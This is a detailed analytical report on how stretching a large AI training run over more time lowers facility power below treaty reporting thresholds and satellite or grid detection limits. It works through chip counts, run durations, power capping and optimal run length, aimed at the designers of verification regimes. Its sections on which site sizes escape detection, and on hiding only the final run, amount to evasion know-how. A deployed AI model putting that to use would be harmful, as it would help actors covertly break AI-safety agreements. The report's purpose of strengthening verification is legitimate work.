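# Stretching AI Training Runs Over Longer Periods to Stay Below Power Thresholds

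## Power, energy and the limits placed on power

Training a large AI model takes a roughly fixed amount of computation, and so a roughly fixed amount of electricity. A developer can run many chips for a few months or fewer chips for longer. The second option, which this report calls stretching, draws less power at any one time. It might therefore keep a data centre below the size at which other governments would notice it or a law would require its owner to report it.

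Stretching training runs to stay below power thresholds matters most to people who design verification, the methods parties to an agreement use to check on one another. Several groups have drafted international agreements that would ban or license the largest AI training runs, because they fear that very capable systems could cause a catastrophe. Such an agreement needs a way to detect a government secretly training a forbidden model, and electricity use is one of the more obvious things to monitor. If a government can evade that monitoring by training more slowly at lower power, designers need to know how much longer the run would take and what the government would give up by slowing it.

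### Training runs and the chips they use

A model like those behind ChatGPT is essentially a very long list of numbers, and a training run is the process that sets them. A computer passes text or other data through the model, measures how far the output is from what the developers want, adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this for weeks or months. Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition. One such operation is a FLOP (floating-point operation), and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it.

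Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, put the total training compute of that year's most powerful systems at about 10^25 FLOP. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four of them would ban training above a set limit, and those limits range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP.

Ordinary processors are too slow for work on this scale, so developers use accelerators, chips built for AI arithmetic. Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022, is no longer the fastest accelerator, but writers on verification still use it as a unit of comparison. Hardware with the combined arithmetic speed of 1,000 H100s counts as 1,000 H100-equivalents, whatever chips it contains. A large run links thousands of accelerators to work as one machine. They sit in a data centre, a building that supplies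 electricity, cooling and network connections. *Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023), a survey of the data centre industry, estimates that 70–90% of a data centre's electricity reaches the computing hardware and 10–30% goes to cooling.

### Why outsiders watch electricity

The chips inside a building can't be counted from outside, but its electricity use is harder to hide, because the power has to come in along a cable or from a generator on the site, and nearly all of it leaves as heat. Owners also rarely publish how fast their machines are, which is one reason Pilz and Heim use a site's power as a stand-in for its computing capacity.

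Wasil and colleagues argue that an outsider who can measure the energy reaching a site with reasonable accuracy should be able to convert the figure into an approximate number of FLOP, and so tell whether the site is bigger than an agreement allows. The measurements could come from instruments on the grid or from grid records obtained by spies. As a precedent, they cite economists who have used gaps between China's reported growth and its energy consumption to suggest that the growth figures were too high. They also concede that coarse measurements may catch only large violations, which matters a great deal for stretching because a stretched run draws less power.

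The research organisation Epoch AI already does something similar in public. Its directory entry *Google Omaha*, last updated in September 2026, estimates that one Google data centre in Nebraska has about 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 megawatts of power for its computing equipment. The estimate is based on satellite images, a model of how much power the visible cooling equipment can support, regulatory filings, and what is known about chip supply and efficiency. However, Omaha is a big site, and Google has not tried to hide it.

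Power readings are also useful at sites that inspectors already know about. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that a meter outside the chips can pick out a training run hidden among other declared work. Stretching a run has little bearing on that case. It is attractive for sites that are undeclared or too small to require declaration.

A sensible regime would also use evidence other than electricity consumption. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists satellite and infrared images, inspections of suspect sites, whistleblower programmes and records of who holds each chip. It notes that whistleblowers and custody records could work even if a cheater split the computing over fairly small clusters. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) would put more weight on tracking chips from the factory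 onwards than on searching for secret data centres. One of their reasons is that a site with 5,000 H100s needs only about 6 megawatts, roughly what 5,500 American homes use, which they think is probably too little to reveal the site.

### From computation to power

Power is the rate at which a site uses electricity at a given moment. It is measured in watts; a kilowatt (kW) is a thousand watts and a megawatt (MW) is a million. Pilz and Heim compare a megawatt to the demand of roughly 1,000 American households. Energy is power added up over time. A site that draws 1 MW for an hour uses one megawatt-hour, and a thousand megawatt-hours make a gigawatt-hour (GWh). The size of a site's cooling plant is evidence of how much power it draws, while its annual electricity bill records how much energy it used. Stretching a training run over a longer period lowers the power it draws but leaves its total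 energy use roughly unchanged.

To see why, start with how much training a group of chips gets done:

**training compute = number of chips × speed of each chip × utilisation × time**

Speed here is the manufacturer's maximum, in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Utilisation is the share of that maximum that does useful training work. It falls well short of 100%, because chips spend a good part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Move two of the terms across and the relation becomes

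**number of chips × time = training compute ÷ (speed × utilisation)**

Nothing on the right-hand side depends on the calendar. For a given model, a given chip and a given standard of engineering, the product on the left is a constant, and the convenient unit for it is the chip-hour, one accelerator in use for one hour. A chip-hour costs about the same electricity whenever it happens. So the energy is nearly fixed as well:

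**energy = chip-hours × power per chip**

**average power = energy ÷ time**

A developer who doubles the time can halve the number of chips, and the average power halves with it.

The calculations below all use one hypothetical run, in which a developer trains a model with 10^26 FLOP on H100s. That is ten times the figure that Wasil and colleagues gave for the leading systems of 2024. Nvidia gives the H100 a maximum of 989 trillion FLOP/s (989 TFLOP/s) in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. The calculations assume 40% utilisation, which is fairly ordinary for a large run, and 1.3 kW per chip, including its share of the server and cooling.

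| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Useful speed of one chip | 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 0.4 | about 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s |
| Chip time | 10^26 FLOP ÷ useful speed | about 70 million chip-hours |
| Energy | 70 million chip-hours × 1.3 kW | about 91 GWh |
| Chips for a 90-day run | 70 million chip-hours ÷ 2,160 hours | about 32,500 |
| Average power over 90 days | 91 GWh ÷ 2,160 hours | about 42 MW |

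These results are calculated from the four inputs, not taken from a published study. A large nuclear reactor produces about 1,000 MW, so it would generate the energy for the whole run in just under four days. The run never draws more than about 4% of that reactor's output, and it would draw less power if it were spread over a longer period.

The figure of 1.3 kW per H100 is probably the weakest of the four inputs. It comes from Scher and Thiergart, who estimate that 100,000 H100s use about 130 MW and cite Nvidia's data sheet for the DGX H100, a server with eight of the chips. Pilz and Heim give that server's capacity as 10.2 kW, or 1.275 kW per chip, so the 130 MW looks like the servers' rated maximum, with nothing added for cooling.

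The figure is still about right for a whole facility, because servers draw less than their rated power during training. In *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024) measured a peak of about 8.4 kW, or 1.05 kW per chip, on an eight-chip H100 server training image and language models. If 80% of a building's electricity reaches the hardware, which is the middle of Pilz and Heim's range, the building draws 1.3 kW per chip. The ends of their range give 1.2 to 1.5 kW per chip, or 38 to 49 MW for a 90-day run, which is precise enough for an order-of-magnitude calculation.

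The accelerator itself accounts for only part of this. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) gives a mean peak of 696 watts for an H100 under a stress test and 72.5 watts for an idle one. If a developer kept all 32,500 chips switched on but worked them only a tenth of the time, the chips would still draw, on average, nearly a fifth of their full power, so stretching a run properly means keeping fewer chips switched on.

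Newer hardware mostly favours the developer. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150 MW Meta data centre with 83,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, or 1.8 kW per chip. Each of those chips does far more arithmetic than an H100, however, so it uses less energy per operation. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that chips' performance per watt improves by about 1.6 times a year. A verification regime based on the 91 GWh figure could therefore miss a developer with the latest chips, who could do the same run on less energy.

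The energy a training run needs also varies somewhat with utilisation, training settings and number format. If each chip kept drawing 1.3 kW, the reference run would need 122 GWh if utilisation fell to 30%, and 73 GWh at 50%. Badly chosen settings can waste much more than that. Latif and colleagues cut the energy needed to train an image classifier by a factor of four by processing 4,096 images at a time instead of 512, but this was a small model on one server, and a developer spending months on a frontier run is unlikely to miss such a saving. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) measured about 50% more energy per additional operation in 16-bit floating-point arithmetic than in 8-bit integer arithmetic.

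These factors limit how precisely an outsider can estimate FLOP from power draw. They weaken the case for stretching much less, because a developer picks the chip, number format and settings once and can then choose the duration more or less independently.

### Detection limits and reporting thresholds

A developer may keep a facility or training run small to stay below a reporting threshold or a detection limit. A reporting threshold is a figure in a law or treaty above which the owner must declare a facility or a training run. A detection limit is the facility power below which a given method of observation no longer reliably finds a site. The two work quite differently, but they are easy to confuse because both are commonly given in megawatts.

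A reporting threshold is a fixed line. Scher and Thiergart suggest, as one possibility, a registry that would cover any data centre consuming more than 1 MW, or about 1,000 H100s. Under such a rule the owner of a 1.01 MW site must register and the owner of a 0.99 MW site need not. The developer knows the figure in advance, can design to it, and breaks no rule by staying just underneath. (Some laws and treaty drafts draw the line by the speed of a group of chips instead, with the same all-or-nothing effect.)

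A rule based on a site's current power consumption leaves out a large building running at low load, while a rule based on installed capacity would include it. A rule that applies to each site separately also gives the owner an incentive to use several.

The chance that intelligence agencies detect a site falls gradually as the site gets smaller, with no sharp cutoff at a reporting threshold such as 10 MW. Developers can only guess at that chance because the agencies do not publish their success rates. Using several detection methods also raises the chance of discovery. If three independent methods each had a hypothetical 30% chance of finding a particular site, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about two in three. Cutting a site from 12 MW to 8 MW lowers the chance of detection by an unknown amount, but it completely removes the duty to report under a 10 MW threshold.

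The gap between the registration threshold and the smallest site that can be reliably detected also matters to the regime's designer. If a treaty requires registration above 1 MW but the available methods reliably find only sites above 10 MW, an unregistered 5 MW site is illegal but unlikely to be found by its size. Between 1 and 10 MW, the rule depends on owners' honesty or on methods unrelated to power, such as informants and chip records.

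### What gives a site away, and at what size

Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, try to identify where the gap begins. They consider facilities of 10,000, 1,000 and 100 H100-equivalents, assuming about 1 kW per H100-equivalent, and ask what an outsider could see at each size and how many ordinary sites look the same. Their data centre counts come from Pilz and Heim.

| Facility power | H100-equivalents | Typical cooling equipment | Data centres worldwide of this size or larger | Other users with a similar steady load |
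|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 10,000 | Cooling-tower arrays or large water-cooled chiller plants | 335 to 1,325 | Smelters, chip factories, paper mills, cryptocurrency mines |
| 1 MW | 1,000 | Air-cooled chillers | Roughly 1,325 to 30,000 | Large hospitals, hotels, cold stores, supermarkets |
| 100 kW | 100 | Packaged air-conditioning units | 10,000 to 30,000 | Mid-size commercial customers, in the millions in the United States |

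(At the reference run's 1.3 kW per chip, a 10 MW site would hold about 7,700 H100s. The difference is not worth worrying about here.)

Seen from above, a 10 MW site looks odd because it has a row of tall cooling towers beside a small building. Its ten thousand H100-equivalents fit in roughly 2,000 square metres, whereas cooling towers usually serve much bigger buildings. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have one, against 3% of those at or below that size. Towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. At 1 MW the operator would normally install air-cooled chillers, which are long boxes on the roof or on a concrete pad, and plenty of hospitals and mid-size offices have those. At 100 kW the whole installation fits in a 12-metre container, with the sort of air-conditioning unit that 43% of American commercial buildings have.

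Electricity records also become less informative at lower power. A data centre has a high load that stays flat day and night, whereas an office building's demand drops in the evening. At 10 MW the electricity company can see that pattern, but it could also come from cryptocurrency mining. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States, with a combined capacity of over 10,000 MW. At 1 MW the flat load could belong to a cold store or a telephone exchange. A foreign inspector also needs the electricity company's cooperation to see the records, whereas satellite observation requires no permission.

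The number of ordinary sites matters as much as the signature, because inspectors would have to check and rule out every lookalike. An inspectorate could check 1,300 data centres in a few years. Checking 30,000 would be a serious undertaking even with full cooperation, and checking millions of commercial customers would be infeasible. The counts are also uncertain. They date from July 2023, before much of the present building boom. Pilz and Heim give them as 70% confidence intervals and, as Koopmanschap and Barten note, warn that the figure for 10 MW and above is probably too low because it misses some corporate and Chinese sites. The 1 MW row is even less certain, because Pilz and Heim made no estimate at that size and Koopmanschap and Barten only bracketed it between the counts for 10 MW and 0.1 MW.

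Koopmanschap and Barten's evidence for how well detection works in practice comes from a classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025, which distinguishes data centres from other buildings in satellite images. It found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four below that level, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW.

Four sites is too small a sample to support a firm conclusion. A method that detected half of all such sites would still miss four in a row one time in sixteen. The largest of the four was 3.2 MW, and the sample included nothing between that and 10 MW, so the size below which the classifier fails could be anywhere in that range. The physical argument about cooling towers supports a drop in detection somewhere between 5 and 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten also give no false-alarm rate for the classifier, which a search of a whole country would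 need. They acknowledge that their 10,000-chip figure rests on a single piece of open research, that smaller sites may be detectable with more effort, and that intelligence agencies may do better than any published method.

A larger gap in the evidence works in the cheat's favour. The 10 MW figure assumes that nobody has tried to hide the site, and the classifier was not tested against active concealment. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that if an owner does try to hide a facility, sizes of 10,000 and even 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out with full confidence, although they consider the larger size difficult to conceal. They are very uncertain about this.

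Public efforts to map data centres also suggest modest expectations for detection. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has looked only for large facilities and has located those that house about 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI as saying that the many sites under 100 MW could add up to significant amounts of AI computing. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* concentrates on sites of at least 50–100 MW, because smaller ones may sit inside existing buildings and lack a clear visual signature. The reference run, at 42 MW, is below that range even before it is stretched. However, these projects rely on public sources and limited resources, and a government enforcing a treaty would presumably search harder.

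The 10 MW figure could be too low for a well-hidden site or too high for a determined intelligence agency. It is still the best published estimate of the power below which satellites stop being dependable, and the rest of this report uses it as one of two test limits. The other is 1 MW, where Scher and Thiergart's registry would begin. At that level, neither cooling equipment nor electricity demand distinguishes a data centre from a hospital. At 90 days, the reference run draws about four times the higher limit and 42 times the lower one.

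## How far power falls when a run is lengthened

At 1.3 kW per chip, the developer of the reference run would have to cut its 32,500 H100s to about 7,700 to get under 10 MW. Those 7,700 chips would need about 380 days to complete 70 million chip-hours. A 1 MW limit would allow about 770 chips, and the run would take 10.4 years. Neither duration includes time lost to chip failures.

| Facility power | H100s | Duration for 10^26 FLOP | Duration for 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
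|---|---|---|---|
| 42 MW | 32,500 | 90 days | 1.2 years |
| 21 MW | 16,200 | 180 days | 2.5 years |
| 10 MW | 7,700 | 380 days | 5.2 years |
| 5 MW | 3,850 | 2.1 years | 10.4 years |
| 1 MW | 770 | 10.4 years | 52 years |
| 100 kW | 77 | 104 years | 520 years |

The last column is for a run about the size of the one that trained Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* examines a hypothetical run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP and puts it at 100 times the size of Grok 4's, which makes Grok 4's about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

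As a rule of thumb, a 10 MW site full of H100s does about 10^26 FLOP a year. Proposed treaty limits range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, and a power limit constrains runs at the top of that range far more than runs at the bottom. A 10 MW site does 10^24 FLOP in four days, and even a 1 MW site needs only 38 days, so a developer breaking the lowest limit has no need to lengthen the run. A run of 10^27 FLOP would take over ten years at 10 MW.

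Epoch AI imagines the 5 × 10^28 FLOP run drawing 10 GW (10,000 MW) for 100 days, spread over 23 sites near gas power plants in the eastern United States. On 10 MW, a thousandth of that power, the run would take 274 years. Finishing in 100 days would require a thousand linked sites of 10 MW each. In a footnote, Epoch AI considers networks of more than 1,000 sites and sees little advantage in data centres that small, "except perhaps for concealing them".

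### Whether the energy really stays fixed

These schedules assume that a run uses the same energy however many chips share the work. Huber, Kieckhefen and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Consumption in Parallel Neural Network Training*, tested something close to this by training the same models on different numbers of chips. One was FourCastNet, a weather-forecasting model:

| H100s | Time | Energy |
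|---|---|---|
| 32 | 20.7 hours | 174 kWh |
| 16 | 32.3 hours | 145 kWh |
| 4 | 105.3 hours | 116 kWh |

Training on 4 chips instead of 32 took five times as long, rather than eight, and used a third less energy. The comparison is imperfect because the 32-chip run processed twice as much data between updates to the model. But the 16-chip and 4-chip runs processed the same amount between updates, and the 4-chip run still used 20% less energy. The simple arithmetic therefore slightly underestimates how much a developer can reduce power by lengthening a run.

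The saving comes from spending less time on communication between chips. Most commonly, each chip or group of chips holds a copy of the model and processes part of each batch, the data used between one update and the next. The copies must exchange results before each update. With fewer chips, each processes a larger part of the batch, so it does more arithmetic per exchange and spends less time waiting.

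The reference run would probably save much less than a third. FourCastNet is a small model that scales badly, whereas developers of large language models put a lot of effort into keeping big clusters busy. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* suggests that a three-month run can keep its chips well used up to about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, 200 times the compute of the reference run. On that estimate, a cluster of 32,500 chips loses little efficiency to its size, so shrinking it to 7,700 chips would recover little. If utilisation rose from 40% to 45%, the 10 MW run would take about 340 days instead of 380.

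A small cluster also avoids the limit on batch size. A developer with more chips can keep them busy by enlarging the batch, but beyond the critical batch size, extra data in each batch improves the model very little. Huber and colleagues saw this when they trained an image classifier on up to 256 chips. Its error rate stayed at about 28% up to batches of 8,192 images and reached 42% at 65,536. In Epoch AI's 10 GW run, the critical batch is about 1.1 billion tokens (fragments of words), and the model is updated 1.8 million times, at just under five seconds per update. On 10 MW, each update would take around 80 minutes, but the training would otherwise be the same. Signal delays between chips also matter less at that pace, because the largest model they allow grows in proportion to the time available.

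Memory limits how small the cluster can be. Epoch AI sees no fundamental barrier to longer training, provided the chips can hold the model and the running figures the optimiser uses to guide each update. Under the standard rule of training on about 20 tokens per parameter (each number in the model), the reference run produces a model with about 0.9 trillion parameters. Training usually needs around 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 15 terabytes here. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so the run needs at least 180 or so chips. A 1 MW site has enough, but a 100 kW site has only 77.

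Many recent models need more memory than this for the same computation. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only some of the parameters, but the chips have to store all of them. For its 10 GW run, Epoch AI assumes 18 total parameters for each one in use, and 500 training tokens for each parameter in use. With the same ratios, the reference run would produce a model of about 3.3 trillion parameters, which would need 53 terabytes of memory. Since 770 H100s hold only 62 terabytes, there would be little room for anything else, so the memory limit for such a model is probably not far below 1 MW. A developer could move some of the data to the servers' ordinary memory and accept slower training.

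Some of a facility's power use also doesn't fall in proportion to the number of chips. When Huber and colleagues used one chip in a four-chip server and left the server's ordinary processors fully available, those processors used 18.9 kWh over the whole training run, compared with 6.7 kWh when all four chips worked, and their share of the energy rose from 27% to 49%. To avoid this, the developer has to take out whole servers. Cooling may also become less efficient, since the air-cooled chillers typical of a 1 MW site are generally less efficient than the cooling towers at larger sites. At 1.5 kW per chip, the top of the plausible range, a 1 MW site can power only about 670 chips and the run takes 12 years.

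Networking calls for a correction in the opposite direction. In the 150 MW Meta data centre that Ardestani and colleagues describe, the network between the accelerators takes 8–9% of the power, and the top of its three layers of switches accounts for about 40% of that. A cluster of 770 chips could probably do without the top layer. None of these corrections changes the order of magnitude.

### Capping power instead of removing chips

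A developer can also lower a site's power by keeping all the chips and running each one more slowly. The operator sets a cap in watts, and the chip reduces its clock speed to stay under it. According to *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026), the power a chip uses for switching rises roughly with its clock frequency times the square of its voltage. A chip with a slower clock can run at a lower voltage, so slowing it can reduce the energy used per operation as well as the power.

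Slowing a chip down eventually stops saving energy, because the chip draws some static power whenever it is on. *Kareus* (2026), a study of training energy, calculates static energy as static power multiplied by time, so it grows as the chip slows down. The setting that uses the least energy is below full power and well above the minimum.

The most direct measurements come from Colangelo, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Job Power Elasticity for Power-Flexible AI Training*. They trained language models on up to 32 H200s, close relatives of the H100 with faster memory, under caps from 200 to 700 watts. For each job they divided the percentage of power saved by the percentage of speed lost, then averaged the result over the caps. Removing chips scores about 1 on this measure, since 30% fewer chips means about 30% less speed. Capping did better than 1 in every job:

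| Type of job | Median ratio of power saved to speed lost |
|---|---|
| Conventional (dense) models, training and fine-tuning | 1.27 |
| Mixture-of-experts models, initial training | 1.43 |
| Mixture-of-experts models, fine-tuning | 2.10 |

Colangelo and colleagues work for Emerald AI, which has a commercial interest in showing that data centres can adjust their power use, though their method looks sound. They measured only accelerator power, which is a bigger problem for a developer under a site limit. An H100 server draws 1.05 kW per chip in training, and the accelerator accounts for only about 0.7 kW of that. If the rest stays constant, a 30% cut in accelerator power reduces server power by only 20%. Capping then beats removing chips only if the ratio is above about 1.5, and the medians for initial training are below that.

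Those medians include some very deep caps, and mild ones do better. Ujeniya, Eitzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era*, ran matrix multiplications on H100s and H200s and found that each extra 100 watts between 500 and 700 added only about 10% to the speed. Going from 700 watts to 500 therefore saves 29% of the chip's power for about 17% of its speed, a ratio of 1.65. At 200 watts the H200's performance dropped sharply, because its memory took so much of the allowance. (They used a more precise number format than AI training does, so the exact figures may not carry over.)

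Ardestani and colleagues simulated a whole site and found that cutting each GB200 from 1,200 to 1,000 watts reduced its speed by 5%, but using the spare power to run more chips raised the site's total output by 9%. At 900 watts the gain was only 6%. If the 9% carried over to the reference run, a developer could finish it on 10 MW in about 350 days instead of 380, but would need about 15% more chips.

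Capping alone can't take the original cluster down to 10 MW. With all 32,500 H100s capped at 200 watts, the site would still draw about 22 MW. Even if the accelerators drew nothing, the rest of the servers and the cooling would take about 14 MW. Under a regime that tracks chips, the developer would also still have to account for 32,500 chips instead of 7,700, and a rule based on installed capacity would count the site at its full 42 MW. Capping can adjust the power of a stretched run, but most of the reduction has to come from using fewer chips.

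Text generation behaves differently because the chip spends much of its time waiting for memory. This affects reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model generates many answers and is rewarded for the good ones. In tests reported in *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026), capping newer Nvidia chips at 400 to 600 watts made no difference to the speed of generation for a single user. With a 300-watt cap, generation was 3.1 times slower and used 2.5 times as much energy per token. *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (2026) reports that lowering the chip's clock speed directly saved up to 32% of the energy and slowed generation by less than 1%. A developer can't assume that a training run would save as much, because slowing one phase of reinforcement learning may leave other chips waiting and still drawing power.

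### What newer chips do to the schedule

A developer with chips newer than the H100 would finish sooner. The GB200, for example, is about 2.5 times as fast as the H100 when both speeds are measured in the same number format. Manufacturers quote speeds in several formats, which can distort comparisons. For its 10 GW cluster, Epoch AI uses a speed of 5 × 10^15 FLOP/s per GB200 (360 × 10^15 for a rack of 72), which is five times the H100's speed in the reference run. But Epoch AI counts 8-bit operations and the reference run counts 16-bit ones, and both chips are about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic.

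The GB200 also draws more power than the H100, so its speed advantage under a power limit is smaller than its advantage per chip. In Ardestani and colleagues' comparison of the two chips at 150 MW, each GB200 trains 2.4 times as fast as an H100 at the power setting they chose, but fewer of them fit, so the whole site is 1.9 times as fast. With that speedup, the reference run takes about 200 days at 10 MW and 5.5 years at 1 MW.

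Epoch AI's inputs differ but give nearly the same result, about 50 GWh for 10^26 FLOP, or 210 days at 10 MW. Epoch AI assumes 8-bit training, which reduces the energy needed, but also 30% utilisation and 2.7 kW per chip, against 1.8 kW at Meta's site, which increase it. A developer who combined 8-bit training with Meta's lower overheads could get below 200 days, perhaps well below, though some training steps still need formats longer than 8 bits.

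A gain of 1.9 times in one chip generation is slower than the trend Scher and Thiergart cite, which is 1.6 times a year, or about 2.6 times in two years. If that trend held, chips four years newer than the H100 would finish the reference run on 10 MW in about two months. A limit set in megawatts therefore gets weaker every year unless the regime lowers it.

### Fitting the experiments under the same limit

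So far we have assumed that the developer has only one run to do and knows exactly how to do it. Real laboratories spend most of their research computing on other things, such as testing ideas at small scale, generating training data, and training models that they never release. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that only about a tenth of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024 went to the final runs that produce released models. For two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, they took total spending from stock-market filings and estimated the cost of final runs from the companies' released models.

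If all of a laboratory's research had to fit under the same power limit as its final run, the schedules would look like this for a final run of 10^26 FLOP on H100s:

| Laboratory | Final runs' share of research computing | Whole programme at 10 MW | Whole programme at 1 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 9.6% | 11 years | 108 years |
| Z.ai | 12.3% | 8.5 years | 85 years |
| MiniMax | 22.6% | 4.6 years | 46 years |

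Denain and Wu warn that their shares measure spending, and that shares of actual FLOP would differ because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do. For a power limit, spending is arguably the better measure, because it roughly tracks chip-hours and a chip sitting idle between experiments still takes up some of the site's power. The estimates are rough, though, and MiniMax's share falls to about 12% without one family of video models whose training cost is especially uncertain.

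Part of the remaining spending was preparation for the final runs, and a secret project could hardly skip all of it. Epoch AI's OpenAI estimate counts only the run that produced the released version of each model and leaves out the "derisking runs" that came before it. Other spending went to basic research and products that a secret project might not need.

A government that copied a known recipe could save more. Denain and Wu point out that a competitor who learns what works from the leaders might reproduce the result for a fraction of the original cost. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea, but Z.ai's doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle it. If preparation took only as much computing as the final run, the whole project would need a little over two years at 10 MW. That assumption is a guess at a favourable case for the cheat, and a project trying to go beyond published methods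 would presumably be closer to OpenAI's figure.

Reinforcement learning also lengthens the final run. Denain and Wu assume that initial training uses 15–35% of a chip's maximum speed. They give 5–20% for reinforcement learning in the main text and 1–10% in the appendix. Suppose half of the reference run's 10^26 FLOP went on reinforcement learning at 10% utilisation and the other half ran at the usual 40%. The run would need 2.5 times as many chip-hours and would take about 950 days at 10 MW. The actual time would be somewhat shorter, because chips draw less power when they are waiting for memory.

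The developer could avoid much of this, because not all experiments have to run at the hidden site. Many are small enough to fall below a treaty's limit on training compute, so a government could run them openly in declared data centres, or finish them before the treaty took effect. It would then have to hide only the final run, and the 10 MW schedule would drop back towards 380 days.

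## How long a training run is worth continuing

A developer who starts a 380-day run today will normally use today's chips and training method throughout, while other people keep improving both. If the run is long enough, someone who starts a few months later with better chips and a better method can finish on the same day with a better model. This limits how far it makes sense to stretch a run, whether or not anyone is trying to detect it.

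Gottbrath and colleagues made this argument before large AI models existed, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (1999). If the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months, a scientist with a big enough calculation gets more done by waiting and buying a faster computer later. *Computational Asteroseismology*, a later work on the physics of stars, gives their rule that scientists shouldn't start a calculation that would take more than 26 months on current computers.

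### Why the best length is 1/g

Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, applied the same reasoning to AI. Their developer wants as much training compute as possible by a fixed date T and has to choose a start date S. The developer spends a fixed budget on chips at the start and keeps those chips to the end. The speed that the budget buys grows exponentially at a rate g, so

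**speed bought at date S = H₀ × e^(gS)**

**training compute by date T = H₀ × e^(gS) × (T − S)**

where H₀ is the speed the same budget would have bought at date zero. A later start gives the developer faster chips but less time to use them. To find the best start date, differentiate the training compute with respect to S:

**rate of change = H₀ × e^(gS) × [g(T − S) − 1]**

This is positive while more than 1/g remains before the deadline and negative after that, so the developer gets the most compute by starting when 1/g remains. The best run therefore has length 1/g, regardless of the budget or the deadline.

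Suppose chips get 2.7 times faster each year for the same money (g = 1), and the deadline is two years away. A developer who starts now gets two years of computing at today's speed. One who waits a year gets one year at 2.7 times that speed, equal to 2.7 years at today's speed. One who waits 18 months gets half a year at 4.5 times today's speed, equal to only 2.2 years.

The rate g is the natural logarithm of the yearly improvement factor, so tripling every year means g = 1.10. Gottbrath and colleagues' doubling every 18 months means g = 0.46, which gives a best length of 1/0.46 years, their figure of 26 months. If chips and algorithms both improve, their gains multiply and their rates add, so the best length is 1/(g₁ + g₂).

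Extending a run past the best length, 1/g, loses little compute at first. By the same formula, a run 1.5 times the best length achieves 91% of the compute the developer could have had by the deadline. This falls to 74% at twice the best length and 41% at three times. A developer with a good reason to stretch a run, such as staying under a reporting threshold, might easily accept the 9% loss.

### Published estimates

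Sevilla and colleagues assumed that computing per dollar doubles every 2.46 years, which alone gives a best length of 3.6 years. They then added algorithmic progress, the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance. They based their figure on research on image classifiers, which found a 44-fold fall in seven years. With both kinds of progress, the best length is 14–15 months, the article's headline result. They also considered rising budgets, since a developer who waits may have more money to spend.

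Epoch AI has since repeated the calculation with newer rates, and so has Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*.

| Estimate | Chips per dollar, yearly | Algorithms, yearly | Spending, yearly | Best length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sevilla and colleagues, chips only | 1.32x | – | – | 3.6 years |
| Same, with algorithms | 1.32x | 1.7x | – | 14–15 months |
| Same, with spending instead | 1.32x | – | 2.8x | 9.1 months |
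| Same, with all three | 1.32x | 1.7x | 2.8x | 6.5 months |
| Same, buying chips during the run | 1.32x | 1.7x | 2.8x | 10.2 months |
| Epoch AI's update | 1.35x | 3x | – | 8.6 months |
| Rahman, no treaty | 1.37x | 3x | 3.5x | 4.5 months |
| Rahman, under a treaty | 1.06x | 1.5x | 1.03x | 740 days |

Since 2022, Sevilla and colleagues have corrected an error in the case with all three kinds of progress, but a copy of *The longest training run* on the forum LessWrong still gives the old answer of about 2.5 months. They added the 10.2-month case in May 2026.

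Most of the gap between Epoch AI's and Rahman's results comes from how they treat spending. Epoch AI thinks a developer can, with some engineering effort, buy more chips during a run and add them to the cluster. The developer then doesn't need to delay the start until its budget has grown, so Epoch AI leaves spending out and gets a 90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. Rahman's 4.5 months assumes that the developer buys everything on the first day. Putting Rahman's three rates into Sevilla and colleagues' formula for buying chips along the way gives about 6.3 months. Spending still has a small effect in that formula because chips that arrive late have to use the method chosen at the start.

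Commercial runs are approaching these limits. Epoch AI found that, among 38 large language models published since 2020 that were each among the five largest of their time, training time had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year. If that trend continued, training time would reach the best length around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. A 380-day run would exceed Epoch AI's central estimate but not its upper limit of 14.2 months.

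Of Rahman's cases, the treaty case is closest to a verification regime. Its rates of progress in chips and algorithms come from correspondence with people who drafted a treaty that would ban training above 10^24 FLOP. The drafters hope to stop this progress completely, but Rahman assumes that a treaty would only slow it. With slower progress, the best length for a training run rises to 740 days, so a 380-day run is easily worth continuing.

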